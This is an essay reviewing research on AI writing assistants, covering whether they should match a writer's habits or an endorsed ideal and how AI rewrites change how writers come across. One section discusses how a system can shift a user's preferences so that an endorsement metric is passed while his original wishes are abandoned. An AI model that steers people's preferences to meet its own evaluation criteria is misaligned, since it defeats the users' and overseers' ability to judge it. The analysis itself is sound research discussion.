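Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) support the second in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, which discusses how an AI system that acts for someone should handle risk, for instance when it books flights or invests savings. They point out that users who think the system could do better may not want it to match their own conduct, and sum up this attitude as "do as I say, not as I do". Someone who always gets to the airport with little time to spare may want an assistant that leaves more.

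However, they connect this slogan with stated preferences, the ones a user reports. They treat *deep preferences*, which would best satisfy a person's deep values and commitments, as a separate category with its own slogan, "do as I ought to, not as I say or do". So "do as I say" is a reason to stop copying Rob's habits, but following it doesn't guarantee writing he would endorse. If he says "make me sound professional", a system that does as he says will write the email he regrets.

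The second premise also fails for habits that a person values for their own sake. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a cautious saver whose adviser makes a reckless bet with her pension and wins. She has lost nothing if she was cautious only to end up with enough money, but if she minds the gamble itself, she has lost something even though she is richer. Similarly, if Rob softens requests only to be polite, he loses nothing when a system finds a better way. But the woman who writes comic verse to her sister would lose the thing she cares about, however good the replacement.

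The third premise rests on responsibility. Marta will hold Rob to what is in the email, and he is the one who has lunch with her. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish tools, which only have to get a good result, from representatives, whom others treat as acting in the client's place. A representative has a special duty to portray the client faithfully. One example is an assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings for a user, perhaps without revealing that it is an AI. They think a representative should normally defer to the client's attitudes, but admit that deference can be ambiguous. A client may be nervous about risky investments this year and also about being poor in retirement, and no portfolio can fully accommodate both fears. Deferring to Rob likewise means choosing between his attitudes when he is busiest and his attitudes the next day.

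On the fourth premise, Gabriel's point that people can be mistaken in what they do counts against treating habit as the standard. It doesn't show that reflection is a better standard, since people also make mistakes when they reflect. The best argument for reflection is that when Rob reflects, he can consider his habits and his reasons for them, whereas he didn't consider any alternatives when he typed "definately".

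The fifth premise is the weakest. Clatterbuck and colleagues set deep preferences aside because these are the hardest to elicit. They suggest that when deep preferences differ from what users say and do, developers should impose standards that don't come from the user's input. That may be sensible when the user is a reckless investor, but in personalized writing it would mean replacing Rob's style with the developer's idea of good prose.

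There is some evidence that asking people works. In the research on risk that Clatterbuck and colleagues review, people's general reports of how willing they are to take risks predict their behavior fairly well. Their choices between imaginary gambles are less reliable, and differ from their choices when real money is at stake. But the researchers could check these reports against behavior, and we can't check what Rob would endorse that way, because his behavior is what endorsement is supposed to correct.

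The argument works well for slips and gaps in skill, where the writer's own standards are clear. For tone and manner, it works only if the system can ask the writer.

### A better apology letter and a worse apology

How a system asks a question can change the answer it gets. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish two judgments that AI developers often treat as the same. A *goodness-of-a-kind* judgment compares things as examples of a type, while an *all-things-considered* preference compares them overall, including on social and moral grounds. Developers who pay people to compare a model's answers usually want to know something specific, such as which answer follows the instructions better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the resulting comparisons are goodness-of-a-kind judgments, even though developers describe them as human preferences.

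Of Rob's three emails, the one he sent is arguably the worst as an apology to Marta, because it suggests a distance between them that doesn't exist. A stranger grading the three might well put it first, since it names the offense, admits the fault and proposes a remedy, with no spelling mistakes.

Asking Rob "Which version is better written?" will therefore collect his judgments about the letters as writing. Asking "Which one do you want Marta to get from you?" comes closer to what he would endorse. The same distinction may help explain why the 1,501 writers preferred the AI's text to their own but objected to how it presented them. They may have been judging it partly as a piece of writing and partly as a representation of themselves.

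More information doesn't remove the difference. Rob could learn everything about how to write apologies and still only be judging the quality of letters. Endorsement has to be an all-things-considered preference, so he needs to think about Marta as well as the text. Spelling is an exception, because "definitely" is the better spelling whoever sends it.

### When a system writes as the person one aspires to be

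*Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing idealized text. It studies *cognitive reframing*, a therapy technique in which people learn to describe their troubles more constructively, so that "I failed" might become "I am learning". In the summer of 2024, 28 participants, 27 of them graduate students, each wrote about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person, with instructions to reframe it but keep the participant's style. Participants rated both versions on scales from 1 to 5.

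| Rating | Average change after the rewrite | Participants who moved in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the person I aspire to be | +0.61 | 53.6% |
| Fits the person I am now | −1.29 | 67.9% |
| Feels like my own text | −1.93 | 78.6% |

Most participants also reported fewer negative emotions afterwards. One said that the rewrite made it clearer "that this is the person that I want to be".

Others missed what the model had removed. One woman had written about all her worries and setbacks up to the last moment, and felt that the model had reduced them to a happy ending. She said it had "smoothed over all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". Another participant accepted that the model's rewrite of his text was valid but said he would never write that way.

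The gap between the two selves could itself be stressful. A man whose visa status prevented him from visiting his family said the rewrite made him feel inadequate, because he couldn't take the steps it called for. Another participant said that so much positivity made "my dark side seem even darker". Higgins's theory would predict something like this, since a text that shows people their ideal self also shows them how far they are from it.

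The study is limited as evidence about writing in someone's name, because participants were writing privately about their own lives and the model changed what they said as well as how they said it. It also didn't compare the idealized rewrites with ones that left the writer's outlook unchanged. People may feel that any machine-rewritten text is less theirs, so we can't tell how much of the loss of ownership came from the idealizing. The ratings are also averages for a small group, and GPT-4o is an old model.

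Even so, the results give reason not to equate endorsed text with the text of one's ideal self. A participant could recognize their aspirations in the rewrite and still not want to put their name to it. One participant objected to a sentence in which the model had her "commit" to embracing her identity, because she wasn't confident enough to say that out loud. Yang and colleagues describe this problem as a system appearing to commit users in advance to a future self they haven't agreed to, and they recommend letting people choose between several rewrites with different degrees of optimism. Similarly, Rob might hope to become a funnier writer without wanting a system to start making jokes for him now.

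### Objections to the endorsed target

**Rob may have no ideal style to discover.** *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research which suggests that people often form their preferences on the spot. They may give inconsistent answers depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. If so, a question about style could create the preference it was meant to measure. Something like this happened to a participant in the reframing study, who had never thought about a past relationship in terms of its benefits until the model used the word "beneficial".

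This objection is right about some features and wrong about others. Rob wants "definitely" spelled correctly however anyone asks him. But he may have no view about whether "can we try again thursday?" is better than "does thursday work?", and his choice between them would be partly an accident. Kanwal and Tran note that choosing changes people's preferences most when those preferences start out weak or uncertain. A system could ask the question in two different ways and treat only a consistent answer as settled. Where Rob has no settled view, the system has no endorsed version to aim at, and his usual wording is a reasonable default. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly say that a good assistant recognizes when two options aren't clearly comparable and leaves the decision to the person.

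**Correcting someone's choices may presuppose a rational self inside them.** In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticize behavioral economists who treat certain choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues argue that these economists picture a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives us no reason to believe in such an agent.

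Their argument draws on the familiar example of a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the display. A customer with perfect information, attention and self-control might still feel more like having cake when cake is at the front and fruit when fruit is. She has made no error in reasoning, so correcting errors wouldn't reveal which one she "really" prefers. Rob could be like her. Formality appealed to him between meetings and lower case the next day, and it's possible that neither reaction was a mistake.

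The objection is easy to answer for spelling, because when Rob corrects "definately" he applies a rule he already holds, and no hidden agent is involved. The objection has more force against claims about what he would want under conditions that never arise. A developer can avoid most of it by relying on judgments people actually make, such as Rob's verdict the next day, and by treating them as his considered view rather than his true self. But the developer then has to justify giving the later verdict more weight than the earlier one. Rob's case offers a plausible justification, because he was thinking about Marta the next day but not between meetings. There may be no such justification if a writer's mood has simply changed.

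**A writer's stated ideal may be a prestige norm.** Ana might say after long reflection that she wants to sound like a native speaker, but she may want this only because people with native-sounding English are taken more seriously. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that social norms can be oppressive and can shape preferences in ways that seem contrary to a person's interests. Frankfurt's test doesn't detect this, because the same pressure may make Ana both want to sound native and want that desire to guide her. Being better informed may not change her preference either, since she could know exactly how unfair the norm is and still need a job that depends on meeting it.

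A system should not refuse her on these grounds, because withholding standard English from someone who has asked for it, for her own good, is paternalism. But the system could distinguish what she adopts to satisfy readers from what she wants for herself. It could ask her which version she would send if nobody would think less of her for either. If she would go back to her own phrasing, she uses standard English only to satisfy readers in certain settings. The system should write it in those settings and not in her emails to friends.

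**An idealized text may mislead its readers.** If Ana's emails are flawless, a new client may expect the same fluency on the phone. If Rob sends Marta a warm and thoughtful apology, she may think he spent time on it. Yang and colleagues cite research in which people found AI-written apologies hollow and wanted more personal cues before forgiving the sender.

People have always tried to present themselves well in writing, and few of us think that a letter is dishonest because a friend checked it. Many writers would also reject a misleading text if they thought about it, so the endorsed target excludes some of these cases, but not all. A man who has no intention of changing might fully endorse a beautiful apology because it will get him out of trouble. That email is wrong, whatever his preferences, because Marta has an interest in knowing whether he means it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that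 a good assistant should respect the preferences and values of other people besides its user. The writer's approval is therefore not enough when the text makes a promise the writer doesn't mean or claims a feeling the writer doesn't have.

### Judging from a later standpoint

The remaining objection is that a writing system can influence the reflection through which users are supposed to judge it. Someone who reads polished versions of their emails every day may come to find their old style embarrassing. Kanwal and Tran argue that if interaction helps to form preferences, a system helps generate the signals it then tries to satisfy.

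They propose several limits on such systems. One is *reflective endorsement*, which judges what happened from the person's standpoint at the end of the period:

*D*(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

τ is the whole course of events up to time *T*, and θ_T is the person's preferences at that time. *D* measures how dissatisfied the person is at *T* with what happened. It is high if they would have preferred some readily available alternative. ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate.

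Rob's formal email fails this test, as it should, because by the next day he would have preferred another version.

The difficulty arises over longer periods. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that we measure formality from 0 to 1. Rob likes his emails at 0.3, but a system writes all of them at 0.8. As he gets used to this, the level he prefers rises by 0.05 a month, until it reaches 0.8 after ten months. The gap between the emails and his preference has then fallen from 0.5 to 0, so he approves of everything the system writes and it passes the test perfectly, even though it never moved towards what he originally wanted.

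Kanwal and Tran's second limit, *bounded influence*, could catch this. It compares the person's preferences with the ones they would have developed under some baseline, and adds up the differences over time. If Rob would have stayed at 0.3 without the system, the difference grows by 0.05 each month and reaches 0.50 after ten months, and the ten monthly differences add up to 2.75. If the maximum allowed total were 1, the system would exceed it in the sixth month.

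However, the result depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline is minimal intervention in some settings, but might be a human tutor in education. If a writing tutor would have made Rob equally formal, the total is 0 and the system has done nothing wrong. The tutor is a fair comparison for someone like Ana, who may want to learn from the system, but a less fair one for Rob, who only wanted help with an email.

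When a person's preferences change, there is not always a right answer about which preference is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some changes come from learning the facts, which makes the later preference better informed, while others come from drift or from a deliberate change in what a person values. If Rob took up fiction and came to love long sentences, he would not have discovered a mistake in his earlier emails, and his new taste would not be a better standard for judging them than his old one.

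One cautious response is to require approval from both standpoints. Kanwal and Tran discuss a related criterion from Carroll and colleagues, under which a system must do at least as well as inaction by the standards of every set of preferences the person might have. They object that inaction always meets this requirement, so the criterion would often recommend doing nothing. The criterion may be too strict for AI systems in general, but it gives sensible results for much writing. Rob would approve of correcting "definately" both at the start and at the end of the ten months, so the system can correct it. He would approve of the capital letters only at the end, so the system should leave them out unless he asks for them.

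## What writers choose and what they object to

A system that leaves out the capitals until Rob asks for them will sometimes withhold a version he would have picked. To find out how often people pick text they partly disapprove of, researchers have to ask the same people which text they would pick and what they object to in it. The largest project to do this included the 1,501 writers mentioned earlier. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Paul Röttger, Kobi Hackenburg, Hannah Rose Kirk and Christopher Summerfield (2026) report five experiments with British adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

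### Two paragraphs about one opinion

In the main experiment, each writer received three political propositions from a pool of 100. One proposition in the pool was that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. For each proposition, the writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, gave at least two reasons as bullet points, and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

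One of three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then wrote another paragraph for the same person. The model received only the rating in some cases and only the bullet points in others. In the rest, it received the writer's full paragraph and an instruction to "rewrite" or "improve" it. The researchers asked writers to edit the AI's paragraph "until you feel that it reflects your opinion". Writers changed it in only 23 percent of cases, and most edits were minor.

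Finally, writers said which paragraph they preferred for explaining their opinion to someone.

| Answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's paragraph, with any edits | 2,835 | 63.0% |
| No preference | 960 | 21.3% |
| Their own paragraph | 708 | 15.7% |

Writers had already written their own paragraphs, so choosing the AI's version saved them no work. In 52.1 percent of the cases where they preferred the AI's paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. This amounts to about a third of all 4,503 cases.

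### How the AI's version changed the writer's image

Another 10,017 people each rated ten paragraphs on 29 attributes of the text and its writer, without knowing who or what had written them. Röttger and colleagues then compared the ratings of each writer's own paragraph with those of the AI's version, leaving out cases in which the writer preferred their own. The AI's version changed readers' impressions on all 29 attributes.

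The writers had also said how they would feel about such changes. They rated statements such as "I am okay with AI writing assistance making my writing seem more relevant" on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) through 50 (ambivalent) to 100 (strongly agree). The next table compares these ratings with the changes, which are in points on a 100-point scale except in the last row.

| Impression | Change with AI | Writers' attitude |
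|---|---|---|
| Quality of the writing | Clearer +9.5, more informative +23.4, more relevant +8.7 | Welcome (80.8, 72.5 and 71.7) |
| Confidence | +7.8 | Welcome |
| Political extremity | +4.5 | Unwelcome (35.0) |
| Emotion | More optimistic +9.6, more hopeful +9.1, less angry −3.7 | Generally unwelcome |
| Background | Odds of seeming more educated ×5.3, of seeming richer ×4.4 | Generally unwelcome |

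The odds in the last row are 5.3 times as high for the AI's version. This means that if half of readers would place a writer above a given level of education after reading the writer's own paragraph, about 84 percent would do so after reading the AI's.

The changes were largest for people whose own writing made the weakest impression. The AI's version made writers who had seemed less confident than 90 percent of the others seem about 18 points more confident, while those who had seemed more confident than 90 percent gained less than 3 points. Some of the hesitant writers may have welcomed this, but others may have sounded hesitant because they really were, in which case the AI's version hid their hesitation from readers.

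Giving the model more of the writer's own words reduced the changes but didn't remove them. Across the 20 attributes with a 100-point scale, the average change was 10.5 points when the model was given only a rating and 4.8 when it rewrote a full paragraph. Even when asked to correct grammar, a model can change how certain a writer sounds. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested models on revising essays that students wrote before ChatGPT existed. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A version of Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, deleted "perhaps" and added a condition about introducing the cars efficiently. A student checking the result for mistakes could easily miss both changes.

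An important limitation is that writers rated general statements about what they would accept, and nobody showed them how readers had interpreted their own paragraphs. Writers who objected to seeming more extreme were objecting to that kind of change in general, and may not have noticed it in the text they had just picked.

### Why warnings made no difference

Röttger and colleagues considered two explanations for the conflict. Writers might not know that AI changes how they come across, or they might know and accept it in exchange for clearer writing. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers repeated the experiment with 669 new writers and showed some of them a warning before they edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose.

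One group of writers read that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant. Another read that it tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their minds. A third read all four statements, and a fourth read none. Writers who saw no warning edited 23.1 percent of the AI's paragraphs and preferred 57.8 percent of them to their own. None of the warnings reliably changed either figure.

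The researchers conclude that ignorance of the risk probably doesn't explain the preference. That seems right, but a writer can know about a general risk without being able to spot it in a particular paragraph. A warning that "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme" doesn't show which sentence does it. The shift is also hard to spot because it averages only a few points on a 100-point scale, and writers who know what they meant can't easily see how a stranger will read it. A fairer test would mark the sentence and show how readers responded to it. Each warning went to only about 150 to 185 writers, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

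### What happened when the drafts became less extreme

In the third experiment, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, Röttger and colleagues tried to prevent the unwelcome change by instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance. The model always worked from the writer's bullet points. It made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme without the instruction and 6.2 points more extreme with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

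The other method, *reranking*, kept the best-scoring of several drafts, as PrefReward does. The researchers trained one reward model to predict how readers would place a draft on the 0–100 scale of agreement, and another to predict from the bullet points how they would place the writer's own paragraph. The program generated ten drafts and kept the one with the lowest value of

*w*(δ) × |δ|, where δ = |*s* − 50| − |*t* − 50|.

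Here *s* is the prediction for the draft and *t* is the prediction for the writer's paragraph. Since 50 is the middle of the scale, δ is positive when the draft seems more extreme than the writer and negative when it seems more moderate. The weight *w* is 0.688 for positive values and 0.448 otherwise, because more writers objected to seeming extreme than to seeming moderate.

Suppose a writer's own paragraph would come across as 70, which is 20 points from the middle. The table scores three possible drafts.

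| Draft comes across as | Distance from the middle | δ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | +10 | 6.88 |
| 76 | 26 | +6 | 4.13 |
| 61 | 11 | −9 | 4.03 |

The program keeps the last draft. The second draft is closer to the writer's own position, but it errs in the direction more writers dislike.

Reranking cut the shift towards extremity by 54.6 percent, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers liked the drafts less, preferring the AI's paragraph to their own in 48.8 percent of cases, compared with 58.9 percent when the researchers did not intervene.

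The likely reason is that readers who found a paragraph more extreme also tended to find its writer more confident and clearer. When the program picked less extreme drafts, those drafts therefore also had less of what writers liked. The AI's boosts to perceived confidence and clarity each fell by about 27 percent, and its boost to how knowledgeable writers seemed fell by about 17 percent.

A clear paragraph may not have to sound extreme. The correlation between impressions of clarity and extremity was 0.52, so differences in one account for only about 27 percent of the differences in the other (0.52² ≈ 0.27). The program scored only extremity. A program that also scored clarity might find drafts that are both clear and faithful to the writer's position, if the model produces any.

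### What the changes did to readers

The last two experiments tested whether the changes had consequences. In the fourth, 802 readers played a trust game. They received 20 pence for each paragraph and could pass any of it to the author. They knew the researchers would triple whatever they passed on, and they believed the author would decide how much to give back. Readers passed on 1.56 pence more when the paragraph came from the AI. The increase was 0.58 pence where the AI had changed the writer's image least and 2.49 pence where the AI had changed that image most.

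In the fifth experiment, 7,996 readers gave their views on political propositions before and after reading a paragraph. The AI's paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than the writers' own paragraphs did. The advantage was 2.87 points where the AI had changed the writer's image most, and there was no reliable advantage where the AI had changed it least.

Röttger and colleagues suggest that the distortion itself produces these effects, but that is hard to establish from these comparisons. They measured distortion across 20 impressions, including clarity and informativeness, so readers may have responded to changes that writers welcomed. The AI also changed weak paragraphs most, so the high-distortion group probably contained more writers whose own text was unpersuasive.

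Either way, the writers had a practical reason for their choice, because the AI's paragraph will often persuade strangers better than the writer's own. The readers may have benefited less, because they may have trusted the author partly on an impression that the author's own words would not have given them.

### Three readings of the conflict

If most writers pick the AI's paragraph but object to part of what it does, which of these shows what they endorse?

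The writers' choice of paragraph was an endorsement. They had both paragraphs in front of them, many gave a relevant reason for their choice, and they kept to it after warnings about the side effects. They decided more carefully than many people do when they click a "use this draft" button.

But writers can't endorse a change they haven't noticed. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with what the writers had reported about themselves, and found that the AI's version made the impressions less accurate. A writer who says the AI's paragraph reflects their opinion better may be right about its arguments but wrong about what readers will conclude.

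Writers may also accept a text only because nothing in it seemed wrong. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) found that people writing with AI accepted suggestions they didn't disagree with, often whether or not these matched their precise thoughts or voice. They also point to growing evidence that writing with AI can change people's opinions. Some writers may have found that the AI's paragraph fitted their opinion partly because reading it had changed that opinion.

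Writers' objections show what they endorse. Whether writers endorse a text depends partly on how it presents them, and the tolerance questions were about that. The questions also covered each change separately, so a fluent paragraph couldn't distract people from it.

The objections don't show how much clarity writers would give up to avoid seeming extreme, because writers could object without giving up anything. If avoiding this mattered more to writers than anything else, the less extreme drafts should have become more popular, but they became less popular. That isn't conclusive, since writers may have noticed the lost clarity but not the restored moderation. Still, a system that acted on the objection alone would have given people drafts they liked less.

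**Writers accept a draft as a whole even when they dislike part of it.** This reading explains both results without assuming that anyone was confused or insincere. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an AI's draft makes a writer seem 10 points clearer, 8 points more confident and 7 points more extreme than her own paragraph does. If she values each point of clarity or confidence at 1 and each point of extremity at −1, the draft is worth 10 + 8 − 7 = 11 more to her than her own paragraph. A less extreme draft that raises the same three qualities by 7, 6 and 3 points is worth 7 + 6 − 3 = 10 more. She therefore prefers the first draft, although it adds more than twice as much of the extremity she dislikes.

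Some of the writers who objected to seeming more extreme probably also chose the AI's text, so there is still a conflict to explain. The reranking weight of 0.688 appears to be the share of writers who objected to seeming more extreme. If so, these writers account for 68.8 percent of all cases, since every writer contributed three. Writers preferred the AI's paragraph in 63.0 percent of cases, so someone who objected to seeming more extreme must have preferred the AI's text in at least 68.8 + 63.0 − 100 = 31.8 percent of cases.

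The third reading is the best supported. On this reading, the writer may endorse neither paragraph. The woman in the example would presumably choose an equally clear draft without the extremity if offered one. A system that treated Rob's click on the formal email as approval of everything in it would learn the distant tone along with the correct spelling.

### How far the result reaches

The writers had little at stake, because they were explaining an opinion to "someone" and no friend or employer was going to read the result. Röttger and colleagues accept that people might check and edit more carefully when the text matters to them. Still, the writers generally rated the issues as fairly important, with a median of 65 out of 100, and the main results held when the researchers excluded cases where the writer knew or cared little about the issue.

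Payment explains the rare edits better than it explains the preference. People who earn a fixed amount for a task have a reason to finish quickly, and editing takes time. Choosing their own paragraph would have taken no longer than choosing the AI's. However, the pay may also have led them to write their own paragraph hastily, and they then compared it with a polished one.

The political subject matter affects which changes people mind. Readers of an opinion piece want information and clear reasons, which the models added more than anything else. In an apology to a friend, extra information may matter little, and a change in warmth could outweigh it.

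Other kinds of writing show parts of the same pattern. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use an AI. Compared with people who didn't have the AI, those who relied on it heavily described their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. They chose how much to use the AI, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. Still, the finding suggests that satisfaction is a poor test of whether a text sounds like its writer.

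In that experiment, heavy use of the AI made essays more neutral, but in the British one, AI made writers seem more extreme. The instructions may explain the difference. The British models always received the writer's position or reasons, with instructions to argue for them, while the Americans could ask for an essay without telling the AI what they thought. In both experiments, the text could misrepresent the writer's view.

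*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) offers some evidence about professional writing, using scientific abstracts. Authors who didn't know whether a person or an AI had written an abstract thought the AI's abstracts were closer to ready for submission and planned to change them less. But people may plan to edit more when they want to sound like themselves. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, 58 of 81 participants said they would want to revise an AI's draft when personal style mattered, 20 would rather write alone, and three would use the draft as it was.

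The most important limit of the British experiments for personalized writing is that the AI had no samples of the person's earlier writing. People were therefore choosing between their own rough paragraph and a polished one in a generic style. They might have preferred a polished paragraph in their own style to either.

*Who Owns the Text?* suggests that personalization may reduce some of the changes people object to. People felt less ownership of a proposal or cover letter written with AI suggestions than of an email they had written alone, by about 1.0 and 0.85 points respectively on a 7-point scale. The gain from a style profile, mentioned earlier, offset roughly half of this loss. Without the profile, some suggestions added confidence and superlatives that the writer's surrounding text didn't support, similar to the unearned confidence in the political paragraphs. The evidence is indirect,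 because each kind of help was paired with a different writing task, and different people received the personalized and generic suggestions.

### How the task changes the choice

If people accept bundles, the text they choose should depend on their goals. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested a similar idea by changing what writers expected to be rewarded for. In one experiment, 200 people wrote a short story, and in a second, 400 people wrote a pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group had an AI assistant, which they had to use at least once and could question up to 15 times.

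The researchers promised some writers a bonus for originality. Only the most original entries would earn a large one, so these writers had a reason to stand out. The researchers promised other writers a bonus for technical quality, which anyone could earn by meeting the standard. All the writers later received the same fixed bonus, but they didn't know this while writing.

To measure how much AI text people kept, Jo and Raghavan divided each camera pitch into overlapping runs of three words. They counted a run as the AI's if it appeared in the assistant's output and the writer hadn't supplied it in the request:

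adoption = runs that came from the AI / all runs.

A 102-word pitch has 100 three-word runs, so if 87 came from the AI, its adoption is 0.87. Median adoption was 0.87 among writers who expected a reward for quality and 0.67 among those who expected a reward for originality. Adoption in the stories, measured with ten-word runs, shifted in the same direction.

Both groups still used the assistant. For the stories, writers seeking originality spent up to 50 percent more time composing their requests, but their stories weren't correspondingly more varied. For the pitches, they put hardly any extra effort into their requests, yet their pitches were clearly more varied than the other group's. Jo and Raghavan infer that much of the variety came from people's own edits. But the original entries scored somewhat lower on technical quality.

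The result makes the few edits in the political experiment look less like a fixed habit, because people who had a reason to avoid generic text kept less of it. Many also said they had tried to make the AI's draft sound more like them, including some who kept most of its words. If Rob accepts 87 percent of what a system writes for his camera pitches, that figure would be a poor guide to how much he would accept in a wedding speech.

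Jo and Raghavan hadn't planned the adoption analysis in advance and treat it as descriptive. The two groups also differed in more than which quality counted, because one was competing for scarce prizes and the other only had to reach a standard. Originality is also a different aim from sounding like oneself, since a writer can stand out from thousands of others by adopting a voice their friends wouldn't recognize. An exact imitation of an ordinary writer may not be original at all.

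### The comparison that is missing

The most direct test would give the same people two personalized versions of a text, one that matches how they usually write and one closer to how they would like to write. No published study appears to have done this, and the closest ones each lack at least one of the two versions.

| Study | What people compared | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | Their own paragraph and a generic AI version | Any personalized version |
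| Yang and colleagues | Their own account of a stressful event and a more hopeful rewrite | An AI version faithful to their habits |

*It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024) comes close in another way. Professional writers used a personalized AI tool and a non-personalized one in random order, and the researchers interviewed them after each session. The same writers therefore judged both tools, but neither tool was designed to write the way the writers would ideally like to write.

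A study with both versions could also separate the three readings. Participants would choose a version, see how readers responded to each, and choose again a week later. If the first choice was an endorsement, most participants should repeat it. If their objections count for more than their first choice, those who chose the idealized version should abandon it once they see that it made them seem more confident or better educated than they are. If they accepted the added confidence only to get the corrections, many should ask for a third version with the corrections but without the added confidence, so the experiment would have to let them edit.

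## What writers recognize as their own voice and what they ask for

Someone who likes the corrections in a machine's draft but not its style can revise the draft until it sounds right, which researchers call *post-editing*. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* measured how close post-editing brings a text to the writer's own style and how close the writer thinks it is, and found that the two differ considerably.

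### Vows and apologies that began as AI drafts

The researchers first asked 88 people when it matters most to them that a text reflects their personal style. The eight most popular answers included wedding vows, apologies, condolence letters and eulogies. Each of 81 new participants then produced six of these eight kinds of text. For each text, they listed content, such as where a couple met, and the researchers encouraged them to invent details to protect their privacy. Participants wrote two of the six texts alone. For the other four, OpenAI's o4-mini model turned the list into a draft, and participants had at least two minutes to make it sound like them.

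To compare styles, the researchers tested six style embeddings and kept the one that was best at matching unaided texts by the same participant. Given one such text and 81 candidates, only one of them by the same person, it ranked the right candidate first 45 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for guessing. The embedding therefore picks up real differences between people, but it is far from a perfect measure of style.

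The next table shows average similarities for the tasks in which participants rated personal style as very important.

| Similarity of the text to | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's unaided writing | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| AI-written texts | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Editing narrowed the gap by about two-fifths, from 0.22 to 0.13. Across all tasks, the shift towards participants' own writing was moderate, with a Hedges' *g* of 0.55 (*g* is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation). The remaining gap was large, at −1.43. The minus sign means that the edited texts were still closer to AI text than to the participant's own.

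The edits still moved each text further towards its editor's own writing than towards other people's, which wouldn't have happened if participants had only made the drafts sound more human. But participants left much of each draft unchanged, and the unchanged parts were similar for everyone. An edited text therefore resembled other people's edited texts more than it resembled its editor's unaided writing.

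Participants themselves rated from 1 to 5 how well each text captured their voice, and whether a friend or relative would think it sounded like something they would write. On average, however, they rated the edited texts as highly as the ones they had written alone (*g* = 0.01, *p* = .9062). If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 91 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for *g* runs from −0.17 to 0.19, so a large difference is unlikely, though a small one is possible. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison. Participants rated the unedited drafts clearly lower, so they weren't simply rating every text highly. Their ratings also agreed slightly with the program's measurements (correlation of 0.244).

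The result applies to people who are willing to edit, since the researchers left out 19 of the 100 participants they recruited because they either never changed a draft or didn't finish. Participants also didn't send any of the texts, and a person apologizing to a real friend might look harder for phrases that sound wrong. The program had only two unaided texts by each participant, written for different tasks from the edited ones. A person's thank-you letter may not show how they would write a eulogy, so the measurements could understate how well people did.

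### Which edits made a text more like its writer

One participant received a draft apology to a friend for shouting at her in a restaurant. The participant changed "behavior" and "realize" to British spellings, added "(wrongly)" to the explanation, and admitted to "causing a bit of a scene in the restaurant to put it mildly!" The edits changed about a third of the words and raised the text's similarity to the participant's unaided writing by 0.20. An AI detector classified the draft as almost certainly machine-written and the edited version as almost certainly human-written.

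Another participant edited a set of wedding vows, replacing "My love" with "My soon to be husband" and "every quiet moment" with "every quiet and loud moments". These edits changed about 9 percent of the words. The similarity to the participant's own writing fell by 0.03, and the detector's score didn't change. In general, texts with more changes were closer to their editors' style, and it made little difference whether people scattered their edits or rewrote a few long passages.

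Some of the edits that helped most look like mistakes. One participant added two lines to a draft, including "Here's to anotjer year of adventures", and left out the space after two commas. The new lines raised the draft's similarity to the participant's own writing from 0.57 to 0.80. When the researchers corrected the apparent errors, the similarity dropped to 0.70, so the errors accounted for 0.10 of the 0.23 gain.

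"Anotjer" is almost certainly a slip, since "j" is next to "h" on the keyboard, but the missing space after commas is a habit that identifies this writer. This participant's unaided texts contained six commas, none followed by a space. The other 80 participants left out the space only seven times in total, while the whole group included it 861 times. We can't tell from the texts whether the habit is a deliberate signature or a gap in skill. The researchers corrected both kinds of error together, so we also can't tell how much each contributed.

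The same pattern appeared across the study. Another program, trained on experts' judgments of which sentences are acceptable English, scored edited texts lower than their original drafts. Texts whose scores dropped more also became more similar to human writing, especially that of the person who edited them. These results support the earlier concern that a system can raise its similarity score by copying its user's mistakes.

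Participants also changed vocabulary and punctuation. Edited texts had five times as many contractions as the drafts. People deleted 23 percent of the em dashes, which are notorious as a sign of AI writing, but they rarely removed words such as "exploring" and "guiding", which the model also used much more often than they did. Some replacements had nothing to do with sounding human. One person changed "cozy" to "comfortable" and another changed "assistance" to "help".

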